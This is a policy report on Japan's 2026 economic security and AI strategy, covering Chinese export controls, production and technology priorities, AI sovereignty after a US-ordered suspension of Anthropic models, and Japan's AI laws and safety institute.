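The Japanese government's model is Ukraine, where people repair roads and power stations soon after Russian attacks, and the return of normal life keeps up morale. The government concludes that the Self-Defense Forces can keep fighting only if they have public understanding and daily life and industry continue. Panel member Kazuto Suzuki made a similar case in a memo attached to the August minutes, adding that wartime factories need a steady supply of minerals and other materials.

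This reasoning underlies the draft's statement that economic and technological strength determines diplomacy and defence. Jiji's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* uses the milder word "depend", which is easier to justify because a rich country can still neglect its armed forces. Under either wording, the new definition is so broad that it is hard to name an industry with no bearing on security.

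Meng Mingming, a Japan specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institute, told CCTV News that Japan was stretching the idea of security to an extreme and building a new system of national mobilisation for war. The reported plans do not support a claim that strong, but it is reasonable to worry about how far the idea of security will extend. The Japanese government addresses this worry in a draft revision of its basic policy under the Economic Security Promotion Act, *経済施策を一体的に講ずることによる安全保障の確保の推進に関する基本的な方針* (2026). Under that policy, the government should regulate only as far as security reasonably requires and tell companies in advance, as clearly as it can, what the rules cover.

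### China's export controls on Japan

The Secretariat's main example of the weaponisation of the economy is China's export restrictions. China began with gallium and germanium in August 2023 and later added graphite and several metals, including antimony and tungsten. In April 2025 it added seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, among other things. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls, which would have covered even some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but then suspended them for a year.

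In 2026, China announced three sets of controls aimed only at Japan. They apply to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses:

- **6 January:** China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military purposes, or to anyone else whose use of them would add to Japan's military strength.
- **24 February:** China put 20 Japanese companies and other organisations on a control list, which bars dual-use exports to them. It put 20 more on a watch list, which means stricter checks on exports.
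- **29 June:** China again announced 20 names for the control list and 20 for the watch list.

The last part of the January ban is the vaguest. Many Japanese manufacturers make both civilian and military products, so Chinese officials could decide that an ordinary commercial order would add to Japan's military strength. The Secretariat said the three announcements were inconsistent with international practice.

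Noriko Endo's paper for the August panel meeting also gave figures for the effect. China had exported no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in high-performance magnets, to Japan since January 2026. Its total rare earth exports to Japan in March and April were more than 80% lower than a year earlier. But shipments to the United States, Germany and South Korea were recovering because China had suspended or lifted controls on them.

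Endo attributed these figures to press reports, without naming the reports or giving quantities, so they are weaker evidence than customs records would be. Some of the fall may also come from China's general controls on seven rare earths, which it introduced in April 2025, partway through the earlier period. The recovery in other countries is better evidence that the measures against Japan had an effect.

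Heat-resistant magnets are used in sonar, the actuators that steer missiles, and electric parts for aircraft. China dominates production of both the metals and the finished magnets, so buying ore elsewhere would not solve the problem. Endo recommended finding other suppliers, changing what Japanese companies need, and stockpiling.

One panel member said the controls showed that the weaponisation of the economy now targeted Japan directly, but that the public did not yet understand how serious this was. Another wanted Japan to keep reasonably good relations with China, its neighbour and a huge market, because dual-use technology also helps the economy grow.

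### Comprehensive national power

The government's answer to such pressure is to strengthen "comprehensive national power" (総合的な国力), meaning all the resources a country can use to protect itself and influence others. The 2022 strategy already uses the phrase, and Phoenix TV reported that the draft would add human resources to the five kinds of power listed there.

The rare earth problem shows why the government wants to treat these together. Japan needs diplomacy to find new suppliers, intelligence to discover where it depends on China, technology to develop substitutes, and money to build stockpiles. It also needs people who can do all this. Suzuki argued that economic security affects, and must draw on, every kind of national power.

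In August, a panel member proposed making human resources the sixth element, arguing that AI and every other field depend on skilled people. The government was already using the longer list in *経済安全保障政策に係るアップデート* (2026), a set of slides that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published in May. According to Newtalk, the government intends the new element to cover training specialists, including in AI.

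The ministry cited a projection that in 2040 Japan would lack about 3.4 million people able to work with AI and robots, and about 1.2 million with a scientific education. A panel member added that about half of the science doctoral students at Japanese universities were foreign, many of them Chinese, and that nearly all of the very best were Chinese. This was especially true in robotics and advanced communications, which are very important for security. The member proposed recruiting more widely, particularly in India and Southeast Asia, rather than accepting fewer foreign students.

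### The five directions

The Secretariat proposed five directions for economic security policy in August:

| Direction | Aim | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| International economic order | Fair and predictable rules that limit the weaponisation of the economy | Trade agreements, shared supply chains with partner countries, aid and investment abroad |
| Society's ability to keep going | A society that can withstand any kind of crisis for a long time | Risk checks, joint exercises with companies, stocks of essential goods |
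| Production capacity | Fewer weak points in supply and a lasting place in world supply chains | Support for whole supply chains, state-owned plants, advance purchase agreements |
| Science and technology | Technology that keeps Japan autonomous and indispensable | Concentrated research funding, protection against leaks |
| AI and data | The AI goal, safer supply chains and better protection of sensitive data | Investment in selected fields, cooperation with partner countries, rules on personal data |

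On the **international economic order**, the Secretariat wanted to strengthen the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, and make full use of existing remedies such as anti-dumping duties. It also proposed "collective" autonomy and resilience, in which partners supply each other when one comes under pressure. In November the government presented this to the LDP as "collective resilience". The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026) describes the aim as reducing reliance on China for minerals, energy and food.

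The crisis in the Middle East had shown why Japan could not manage alone. The government could release oil stocks and look for other suppliers, but Japan also imports medical supplies and other goods from Asian countries that were themselves short of fuel. The government therefore launched Power Asia, a partnership worth about 10 billion dollars, to help those countries secure energy and keep their supply chains working.

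For **society's ability to keep going**, the Secretariat proposed that the government repeatedly examine the risks facing important industries, test them in tabletop exercises with companies, and then change policies and business practices. The checks would cover food, medicines, fuel, electricity, communications and water.

A panel member said this could deter an attack, because another country has less reason to cut off supplies or launch cyberattacks to make Japan change a policy if it expects Japanese homes and factories to carry on. The member wanted the three documents to require minimum service levels, alternative supply routes and recovery targets, with the details in lower-level plans. Without such targets, it would be hard to tell whether Japan had become more resilient.

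The state would become most directly involved in **production capacity**. The Secretariat held that the ability to produce is itself a deterrent. It wanted to support supply chains from raw materials to recycling, including ordinary chemicals and parts for future products such as humanoid robots. It also wanted factories that could switch to other products during a shortage.

Some production is important in a crisis but unprofitable in normal times. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the state buys the factory or equipment and hires a private company to run it, so the state pays for capacity it may rarely use. In an advance purchase agreement, or offtake, a buyer promises to take some or all of a factory's planned output for a set period. The company can then borrow money and hire staff knowing it will have a customer.

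Offtake seems better suited to products with an uncertain market than to plants that would stand idle until a war. One panel member recommended it for fields that will matter in the future but where Japan is not yet competitive. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry noted that the United States uses both GOCOs and long-term purchase contracts. Both tools move risk from companies to taxpayers. If the government chooses badly, it could own a factory nobody needs or overpay for goods.

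The government already plans to use government-owned, contractor-operated plants (GOCOs) for weapons. Under a separate defence industry strategy, a new public body would own plants for important equipment that sells poorly in peacetime, CCTV News reported in *日本推动修订“安保三文件” 日媒披露“防卫产业基础战略”部分内容* (2026), citing Kyodo. Private companies would run the plants. The government would also offer loans and subsidies to civilian factories that agree to make defence equipment in an emergency.

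The planned body is part of what the government calls a "virtuous circle" between defence and the economy. 洪 (2026), in *日本修訂安保3文書 以國防與經濟良性循環為支柱*, relayed an Asahi Shimbun report that the defence and economy ministries would jointly oversee it. It might also support research and invest in start-ups, and the government hopes to bring traditional weapons makers together with AI and drone companies, universities and banks. The government plans to submit a bill to the next ordinary session of the Diet. The circle would work only if defence orders led to products that civilian customers or other countries also wanted, because otherwise the economy would just be paying for defence.

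On science and technology, the Secretariat wanted Japan to compare its strengths with those of other countries and then concentrate research money on selected fields. It also proposed tighter protection against leaks through people, goods, investment and cyberattacks.

The November draft seems to keep much of this. Newtalk mentions continuous risk assessment, alternative suppliers, a stronger production base and sea transport, all of which fit the August proposals.

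### What the 2026 amendment already changed

Some of these tools do not depend on the new strategy, because the Diet put them into law on 10 June 2026 when it amended the Economic Security Promotion Act. The amendment revised three of the act's four existing schemes:

- The government can now support services, as well as goods, that are essential to the supply of critical products.
- Health care joins the essential infrastructure covered by the act, including certain hospitals and organisations that handle medical data and payments.
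- More research funds can set up councils in which the government works closely with the researchers it supports.

The Diet also created a scheme under which the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can use a new account to invest in private companies' overseas projects that are important to economic security. The bank can accept a subordinated position, meaning it takes losses before other investors, to make private investors more willing to join. A mine or processing plant outside China would be an obvious candidate, though a new mine can take many years to open.

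The law also adds a council in which officials and companies share information about threats. Its members have a legal duty of confidentiality and face the same penalties as civil servants for breaching it. The government will also set up an economic security think tank inside the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, a public research body, to bring together experts on diplomacy, intelligence, defence, economics and technology. The changes take effect in stages, up to 18 months after the law's promulgation.

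At an upper house committee hearing on 4 June, Mikishi Daimon of the Japanese Communist Party argued that Japan should choose its own international economic strategy instead of following the United States, according to Shimbun Akahata's *自主的な経済戦略こそ* (2026). The government's emphasis on autonomy partly answers his objection, but much of its policy depends on working with the United States and other partners.

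### Should Japan be able to retaliate?

The five directions are mostly about making Japan harder to hurt. Suzuki argued in the August memo that this was necessary but not enough, because Japan should also be able to retaliate against a country that cuts off supplies. Japan would need products that others cannot replace and a legal way to withhold them. Suzuki compared this to Japan's principle of never attacking first, since Japan would not use its products to pressure another country unless that country did so first.

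Suzuki cited the European Union's anti-coercion instrument as a model, a law that lets the EU answer economic pressure with restrictions of its own. Suzuki also wanted a strategy for controlling escalation and keeping communication open. At least one other panel member supported the idea. In April, a member of an economy ministry advisory council had called for something similar, complaining that Japan did not make good use of the indispensability it already had.

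Another panel member doubted that Japan could do this alone. The EU acts on behalf of many countries, and its possible measures include limiting access to its banking, insurance and financial markets. The member pointed out that even the EU had never used the instrument as of August 2026.

That record may mean that the threat discouraged coercion or that other countries did not believe it. The more serious problem is that Japan's market is smaller than the EU's, and a threat to close a market works best when the other country earns a great deal there. Japan also still needs Chinese materials, so China could respond by cutting off more of them.

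A third view was that Japan should set rules for deciding when coercion has occurred and use countermeasures available under existing laws, rather than copy the EU's law. It should act together with the rest of the G7, the EU, Australia and other partners. Retaliation would be a last resort, and a shared system for helping the target country would matter more. This is more realistic for Japan, but it depends on partners accepting losses for Japan's sake. In May 2026 the G7 trade ministers said they were ready to act against economic coercion where necessary, but they had not agreed what each country would do.

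One member wanted to make "collective economic security" a pillar of the new strategy. Another pointed out that collective security literally means a common system that includes possible enemies, whereas this proposal seemed to mean a group of friendly countries acting against an outsider. Japan would have to decide which countries belonged.

CCTV News and Newtalk describe collective resilience in their accounts of the November drafts. This would help Japan endure pressure but would not by itself punish the country applying it. Neither account mentions an anti-coercion law, and Jiji's does not either.

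### Which technologies should Japan develop itself?

A country with limited money and few researchers cannot develop everything. Kazuhito Hashimoto of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public research funder, gave the panel a way to choose. It was designed for the K Program, a government fund for technologies important to economic security, but Hashimoto thought it would also work for defence research. It sorts possible projects into four classes:

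| Class | What Japan would do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Develop alone | Develop and keep the technology itself | There are few other sources, and losing the supply would be disastrous |
| Develop jointly | Share the work with friendly countries | Trusted partners can contribute skills, money or technology |
| Rely on friends | Use what friendly countries have developed | Supply is dependable and Japan could replace it if necessary |
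| Supply for leverage | Develop the technology alone, then supply it to friendly countries | Japan leads in something that others cannot easily replace |

Hashimoto argued that the usual way of choosing projects would miss the last class. If officials ask only where Japan is vulnerable, they will find technologies it lacks, not those that could give it influence. They should therefore ask separately where Japan has an advantage or could soon gain one, and then compare the answers with ideas from companies and universities.

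A project that meets a security need and already has a promising technology would get high priority. If Japan has no suitable technology for a need, the government would set aside money to develop one over a longer period. A good idea with little connection to any threat would go to another research fund.

To choose a class, officials would consider whether Japan could replace a foreign supplier in time, and whether it could catch up with competitors at a reasonable cost. They would also identify the exact step in production that other countries depend on, and check that Japan could share the technology without leaks. Hashimoto wanted them to look at how each country has used export controls in the field concerned, rather than simply label it friendly or unfriendly, since a reliable military ally may still restrict a particular technology.

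The government should not put everything in the first class either. Developing too much alone would waste money, while relying too much on friendly countries would leave Japan with nothing that others need. Hashimoto suggested reviewing the choices regularly, perhaps every year, because technologies become outdated and relations between countries change.

The leverage in the fourth class is mainly over friendly countries, since they would receive the technology. It could make them more willing to keep supplying Japan and to help in a crisis, but it would deter China less than the retaliation Suzuki had in mind. It could also strain the cooperation behind collective resilience if partners came to see Japanese technology as another dependence to reduce.

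## How would Japan depend less on foreign AI?

Japan relies on other countries in every layer of the AI stack. It is most exposed in advanced chips, cloud services and general-purpose models, which come mainly from American companies. It is strongest in chipmaking equipment and materials, and in the data its factories produce.

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for almost three weeks. The expert panel discussed the case at its August meeting, and members proposed several ways to prepare for another shutdown. They disagreed most about whether Japan should own the AI it uses or make sure it can switch to another.

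### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Main foreign dependence | What a cut-off would do | Japan's strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Imported oil, gas and coal | Raise prices and, in a long crisis, leave less electricity for computing | Power equipment, nuclear plants |
| Data centres | Servers and parts | Slow repairs and expansion | Cooling systems, submarine cables |
| Chips | American designs, made largely in Taiwan | Stop new computing capacity from arriving | Chip-making equipment and materials |
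| Cloud | Large American companies | Make data and software unreachable, perhaps at once | Some smaller domestic providers |
| Data | Software that prepares data for AI | Leave companies with records that are hard to use | Records and know-how from factories, hospitals and care homes |
| Models | American services, and American and Chinese open models | Stop online services at once, but not models already downloaded | Models for robots and single industries |
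| Applications | American services, and Japanese products that run on foreign models | Force staff to do the work by hand or change software | Close knowledge of each industry |

A cut-off in the lower layers would usually take effect slowly, because chips already in Japan would keep working and fuel stocks would last for a while. But suppliers of cloud services and online models run them on their own computers and can close an account within minutes.

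The **chips** that train and run large models are mostly American designs, especially Nvidia's, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. But chip factories also need Japanese products. According to the LDP's May white paper, Japanese companies hold 78% of the world market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, 53% for silicon wafers, and 76% for machines that test logic chips. The party warned that Japan's shares in some kinds of equipment were shrinking.

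These products give Japan influence over chip makers, but they cannot replace missing processors. If Japan withheld photoresist in a dispute, it would also reduce its own supply of chips.

In January 2025 the United States published an export rule that would have sorted the world into three groups, with different access to advanced AI chips and certain closed models. That May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry noted in a draft action plan, *経済安全保障に関する産業・技術基盤強化アクションプラン（再改訂）（案）* (2025).

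Japanese companies have a lot of valuable **data**, but they often need foreign software to use it. This software, called middleware, gathers records from machines, documents and workers and turns them into a form that AI can read. The LDP warned that a few foreign companies were coming to dominate this market and called for a Japanese alternative. One member of the expert panel wanted a national project on ontologies for highly confidential fields. An ontology is a structured description of how things relate, such as which machine makes which part for which customer.

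For **models and applications**, the government has largely chosen to compete in selected fields. The economy ministry wrote in its 2025 plan that Japan could not realistically catch up in the short term with the United States and other leaders in general-purpose AI. It favoured AI for particular uses, which would draw on Japanese data.

The LDP calls AI for a single industry "vertical AI" and cites a forecast that the Japanese market will reach about 3 trillion yen in 2030. It sees opportunities in manufacturing, finance and drug discovery, in services with worker shortages such as logistics and care, and in public administration. Latecomers have a chance because success depends partly on unwritten workplace knowledge that general models have not learned.

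The party acknowledged that a better general model could eventually replace the specialised ones. A second weakness is that many industry applications run on someone else's general model. A Japanese maintenance system that depends on an American model would stop working if that model became unavailable, however good its Japanese data were.

### The power grid limit on data centres

Even if more computing moved to Japan, the country would still depend on imported energy, because it buys almost all its fossil fuels abroad. Noriko Endo argued in a paper for the August panel meeting that a Japanese cloud service running on Middle Eastern gas is not fully sovereign.

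Endo thinks the immediate obstacle is a lack of power lines and grid equipment rather than power stations. Endo cited press reports that new facilities in Inzai, a city near Tokyo with many data centres, might wait up to ten years for electricity. Investors who can afford to build a data centre may therefore be unable to run it.

Nuclear power would reduce the need for imported gas. But building a data centre beside a nuclear plant has limited benefit, because the plant's transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and do not lower it for nearby customers. A data centre can instead contract for nuclear power from elsewhere on the grid, but it still needs a grid connection, and transformers are in short supply.

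The LDP proposed spreading data centres across the country, including smaller modular ones that companies can build in stages. It would prioritise domestic sites for government, essential infrastructure, sensitive data and systems that control machines in real time. Japan could use foreign data centres for some other work. The party also wanted to develop chips and servers that send data by light instead of through electrical wiring, to save power.

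Endo also had a military reason for supporting spreading data centres out. One huge domestic facility might satisfy a demand for sovereignty but would be an attractive target in a war. Endo wanted the government to protect data centres and major substations as essential infrastructure, and to treat grid planning as part of security policy instead of leaving it to the economy ministry.

### The suspended Anthropic models

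The August minutes mention a US government decision that temporarily stopped the supply abroad of an Anthropic frontier model, but do not name the model. The description matches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was for approved organisations, mainly for cyber defence.

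On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not technically separate foreign users from Americans, according to 新田 and 田邉 of the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo in *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* (2026).

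A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Buying the models through a cloud company did not protect customers. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to remove access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said officials had not given details in writing, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The Daiwa researchers were also puzzled by the decision but could not rule out that the government had unpublished information.

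The United States let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the US commerce secretary had confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown. According to the timeline in *Fable 5 の提供再開が示す AI 規制の限界* (田邉 and 新田, 2026), foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than some American organisations did.

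There is little evidence that the shutdown caused serious harm in Japan. In their June report, the Daiwa researchers wrote that large Japanese banks had to reconsider work processes they were introducing, but did not name the banks or estimate the cost. The banks had been testing Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the order did not name, so it is unclear how directly the shutdown affected them.

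Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for most companies to come to depend on it. Customers could also return to less powerful models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) reported were still available. The same order would do far more damage if it covered a model that hospitals or factories had used every day for a year.

The case still showed that a friendly government could cut off access to a leading model overnight. 新田 and 田邉 call it the first time Washington had used export controls to restrict access to an advanced AI model directly, rather than to chips or computing power.

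### The CLOUD Act and data held in Japan

Storing data in Japan does not always keep it out of reach of foreign authorities. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities require providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Endo pointed out that this can include data on a server in Japan if an American company runs the service.

Under the law, US officials still need a warrant or another legal order to access Japanese files. A customer can also encrypt data and keep the key, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage but less well for AI, because a model usually needs unencrypted data.

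Endo therefore preferred to think in terms of "operational sovereignty", which depends on three things besides location:

- who has the highest level of control over the system
- which country's staff actually operate it, including at night
- who holds the encryption keys.

Another panel member wanted data to be stored in Japan, governed by Japanese law and handled by an operator under Japanese jurisdiction. Taken strictly, this would keep American cloud companies out of such work, although a Japanese company might still run American software in its own data centre.

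The CLOUD Act concerns disclosure of data and does not give the United States the power to shut down services. Endo considered a shutdown the greater danger in a crisis, because sanctions or political tension could lead a provider to suspend a service or refuse to renew a contract.

### "Sovereign AI" and "AI sovereignty"

The LDP wanted to move from "sovereign AI" (ソブリンAI), in the narrow sense of a general model built in Japan, to "AI sovereignty" (AI主権), because a model alone would not give Japan enough control to keep essential systems running and bargain with suppliers.

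A country could have sovereign AI in the narrow sense without AI sovereignty. For example, a Japanese company might build an excellent language model but run it on an American cloud service with imported chips. If the cloud provider closed the company's account, the company would still own the model but could not use it until it found other computers. Japan could also have considerable AI sovereignty while using foreign models, if it had trustworthy alternatives and could switch between them.

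The party called its aim an "open" form of sovereignty. In defence, essential infrastructure, government and advanced research, Japan would decide where it needed its own data, computers, models or operators. Ordinary businesses could still use the best foreign technology.

The LDP also cared about what an AI system is designed to maximise. A model that allocates hospital beds might be designed to put speed, fairness or low cost first. The party wanted Japan to be able to compare several models and see which values guided their answers. Owning a model would not by itself remove this concern, since its Japanese designers would still have to choose which values to put first.

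Other writers do not always follow the party's distinction. 田邉 and 新田 define sovereign AI broadly, as securing a country's autonomy in developing and operating AI, which is close to what the LDP calls AI sovereignty. A call for "sovereign AI" in Japan may therefore mean anything from a national language model to a plan for reliable suppliers.

### The rival answers

**Preferring Japanese models.** One panel member argued at the August meeting that foreign models are hard to inspect and may reflect another country's biases, and that their suppliers could change or withdraw them. The member wanted the government to favour domestic models in defence and essential infrastructure, and to be a dependable early customer so that developers could plan ahead.

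This would reduce the risk of a foreign order stopping an essential system. But users would have to accept worse performance every day in return, and a weaker domestic model might miss a cyberattack that a better foreign one would have caught. The same member accepted foreign models in fields such as advanced science, where the best performance is especially valuable.

The Daiwa researchers advised companies to use models from more than one supplier and to plan how to switch if one becomes unavailable. For confidential work, they suggested running models on a company's own computers or a private cloud. These steps cost less than building a leading model, and companies can start immediately.

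However, several suppliers may share the same weakness. 新田 and 田邉 considered a scenario in which the United States extended its restrictions to all the most advanced American models. A Japanese company that had contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could then lose access to all three. Open models offer more protection because a supplier cannot remotely delete a copy that a customer has downloaded. The customer could still lose updates and technical support, though. But many of the best open models are Chinese, which creates a different problem for sensitive work.

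**Securing guarantees from American companies.** The panel member who favoured Japanese models in sensitive fields also wanted conditions on the use of American ones elsewhere. Their suppliers would have to promise Japan continued service, access to the latest models and explanations of their safety, on the same terms they give the US government.

Such a promise could protect Japan against a commercial decision, like a company giving American customers priority when computing power is scarce. It would do little against an export order, because even with one Anthropic could not lawfully have continued serving Japan in June 2026. Japan would also need a commitment from the US government, which might not hold in an emergency but could at least provide for advance notice or an exemption for essential services.

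Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others were developing a common scale for judging how serious a safeguard failure is. Daiwa researchers 田邉 and 新田 also wanted Japan to join this work early, because the US government may use such standards when it decides whether to restrict a model.

**Japan could keep the ability to build its own models.** The panel member who wanted Japan to keep developing AI despite its weaker position argued that today's leaders may not stay ahead because AI changes quickly, and that foreign supply could stop at any time. Researchers who have trained large models could also adapt an open model in an emergency, which would be much faster than starting from nothing.

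Keeping a team useful could be expensive, since it needs powerful computers and regular practice. If its models fall too far behind, companies may refuse to use them even during a cut-off. 新田 and 田邉 thought the shutdown justified reviewing Japan's support for advanced general models, because government plans seemed to emphasise physical AI.

Japan could combine these approaches. One panel member suggested that Japan keep buying some products indefinitely, make others now, and buy a third group only until it can make them itself. Another proposed defining autonomy as Japan's freedom to choose which capabilities it secures with friendly countries.

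### Endo's switching-time test

Endo proposed a target for how easily and quickly Japan could replace a supplier, regardless of the nationality of the supplier's owner. Endo reasoned that complete self-sufficiency is impossible because even a Japanese AI service needs electricity, fuel and equipment that may come from abroad.

A target for domestic ownership would not by itself prevent Japan from relying on a single supplier. Endo argued that if there is only one Japanese supplier, Japan merely replaces dependence on foreign companies with dependence on one domestic company. That company could still suffer a cyberattack, an earthquake, bankruptcy or a serious software fault.

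Suppose a water company uses AI to find leaks and can manage without it for one day. If it hired one Japanese supplier and that supplier failed, the company would need 60 days to find another, move its data and test the new system. If it instead hired two foreign suppliers from different countries and kept the second ready, it could switch in four hours.

Assume that each supplier has a 5% chance per year of a stoppage lasting at least 60 days, and that one supplier's troubles do not affect the other. With the Japanese supplier, the company would lose an average of 5% of 60 days, or three days a year. With the foreign suppliers, it would normally lose only four hours when the first one stopped. It would lose 60 days if the second had stopped too. The average comes to about four hours a year:

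5% × (95% × 4 hours + 5% × 1,440 hours) = 3.8 hours

| Test | One Japanese supplier | Two foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese ownership | 100%, so it passes | 0%, so it fails |
| Another supplier ready | No | Yes |
| Time to switch, with a limit of one day | 60 days, so it fails | 4 hours, so it passes |
| Average time without AI per year | 72 hours | About 4 hours |

The result depends on the two foreign suppliers being independent. If both were American and a single US order stopped them together, the second would be useless as a backup, and the average loss would rise to 72 hours. Nationality therefore still matters under Endo's test because it is one sign that suppliers might fail at the same time. A Japanese supplier with a foreign backup, or the reverse, would avoid this problem.

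A company can also easily underestimate how long switching will take. A replacement model may give different answers to the same instructions, so staff need to test it on real work before an emergency. The company might also discover that nobody knows how to move the data from some older systems.

The test also does not measure secrecy, since a foreign service could be easy to replace and still have to disclose Japanese data. Endo addressed secrecy separately, proposing that the government sort its information by importance and set rules for each level on how far to isolate the system, who may use and operate it, and who keeps the encryption keys. The US Department of Defense already has such levels for cloud services, but Japan has no comparable system linking the secrecy of information to the type of cloud that may hold it.

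## What laws, money and programmes stand behind the goal?

Japan has had an AI law since 2025 and adopted its second national AI plan in July 2026. It also funds computing power, chips, research and AI models for robots. Most of these measures were in place before the Secretariat presented the AI goal in August 2026, so the government did not design them to reach a particular rank.

The fiscal 2026 budget already includes 387.3 billion yen for robot foundation models. The government also uses much larger figures, which add up to about 100 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, but these are assumptions about combined state and company investment.

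### The AI Promotion Act

The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to encourage the development and use of AI. The government can investigate AI services and give their providers guidance, but it cannot punish a company that ignores that guidance. The act also provides for a national AI plan.

The government now wants stronger powers. On 27 November 2026, its AI strategy panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, as Jiji reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

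A Cabinet Office working group had discussed a similar outline on 18 November. The outline covers AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks. Providers would have to take safety measures and report to the government, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞.

Only companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order would face penalties, so a company would not be penalised simply because a criminal misused its model. The rules would also cover foreign providers, which is essential because the leading models come from abroad. However, Japan may find it hard to enforce an order against a company with few staff or assets in the country.

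The government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council has also begun discussing how to loosen other regulations that hold back AI and automated driving, and plans to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. This work is compatible with the effort concerning a few very powerful models because it addresses obstacles to everyday use.

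### The national AI plan

The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. Takaichi had already asked for a fuller version by summer 2026, including investment targets, regulatory reforms, training and a data strategy, as the Cabinet Office noted in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026. It promotes AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves, and aims to avoid dependence on particular suppliers or countries, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

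The Cabinet Office's draft of that plan, *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), has four parts: using AI, developing it, making it trustworthy, and adapting work and education to it.

The plan concentrates on vertical AI, which specialises in one industry, and physical AI. The government expects vertical AI to help physical AI. For example, a maintenance company might use vertical AI to record how experienced workers diagnose a fault, and a robot could later use those records to do the repair. This depends on companies collecting the data in a usable form and agreeing to share it.

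A privacy bill before the Diet in mid-2026 would let companies share personal data without each person's consent if the recipient used it only for AI development that counts as producing statistics or something similar. The bill would also introduce financial penalties for breaking the conditions.

The government is trying to set an example by making its own AI system, Gennai, available to about 180,000 officials. It plans to add AI agents and more Japanese models, and to release the software as open source so that local governments can use it. Officials should be able to choose between models instead of relying on one supplier.

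The economic case rests largely on Japan's shortage of workers. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) cites an estimate that robots, automated driving and AI could reduce working time by an average of 17.2%, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The estimate covers what the technology could do, not whether companies will adopt it.

### Safety and the AI Safety Institute

The government calls its approach to safety "responsible agile governance", meaning it intends to keep changing the rules as the technology changes. The draft plan identifies three kinds of risk from AI agents: a single fault could spread through many connected systems, it could become unclear who is responsible for a decision, and AI could carry out cyberattacks by itself.

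The response combines rules, technical controls and better management inside organisations. In December 2025, the government also adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, which it expects companies to follow voluntarily. Voluntary rules are quick to update, but they work poorly when a company sees an advantage in ignoring them. The November bill would partly fill this gap.

Japan's AI Safety Institute is the public body that tests AI models. Under the plan, it would:

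- write guidance on the safety and security of AI, including agents
- test powerful models for risks to national security
- collect and share information on weaknesses and incidents
- help develop international standards.

The government wants to hire more technical experts for the institute, build better testing facilities, and set up a system for passing the results to ministries so that they can change their rules. The institute's role is to test and advise, so its influence depends on whether ministries act on its findings. It exchanges information with its American and British counterparts.

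Cybersecurity became urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry cited a British test in which the model completed 73% of expert-level tasks that no model could solve before April 2025. On 1 May, the economy minister met electricity companies and other infrastructure operators. The ministry asked the main electricity companies to check their computer systems and report in about a month.

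Concern about such models also shaped the July revision, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). The plan includes Project YATA-Shield, a package of measures. The government will warn infrastructure operators about new threats, strengthen protection starting with finance, and use powerful AI to look for flaws in its own important systems. The Safety Institute will assess how well different models perform cyber tasks.

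Japan also wants to lead international discussion of the most powerful AI. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and plans to host an AI summit soon. But at an AI safety meeting in France in November 2026, Takaichi called for closer cooperation and then did not sign the closing document, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

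### The 17 strategic fields

The government has chosen 17 strategic fields for public and private investment. Its Japan Growth Strategy Council has a working group on AI and semiconductors, which first met in February 2026 and treats the two as connected parts of the AI stack.

According to the minutes of the expert panel's August meeting, one member proposed that the government and companies share the risk differently in each field. Under this proposal, companies would pay where Japan is already competitive, and the government would use advance purchase agreements where Japan is not yet competitive. For defence, disaster prevention and other public goods, the government would take the lead and provide the first orders.

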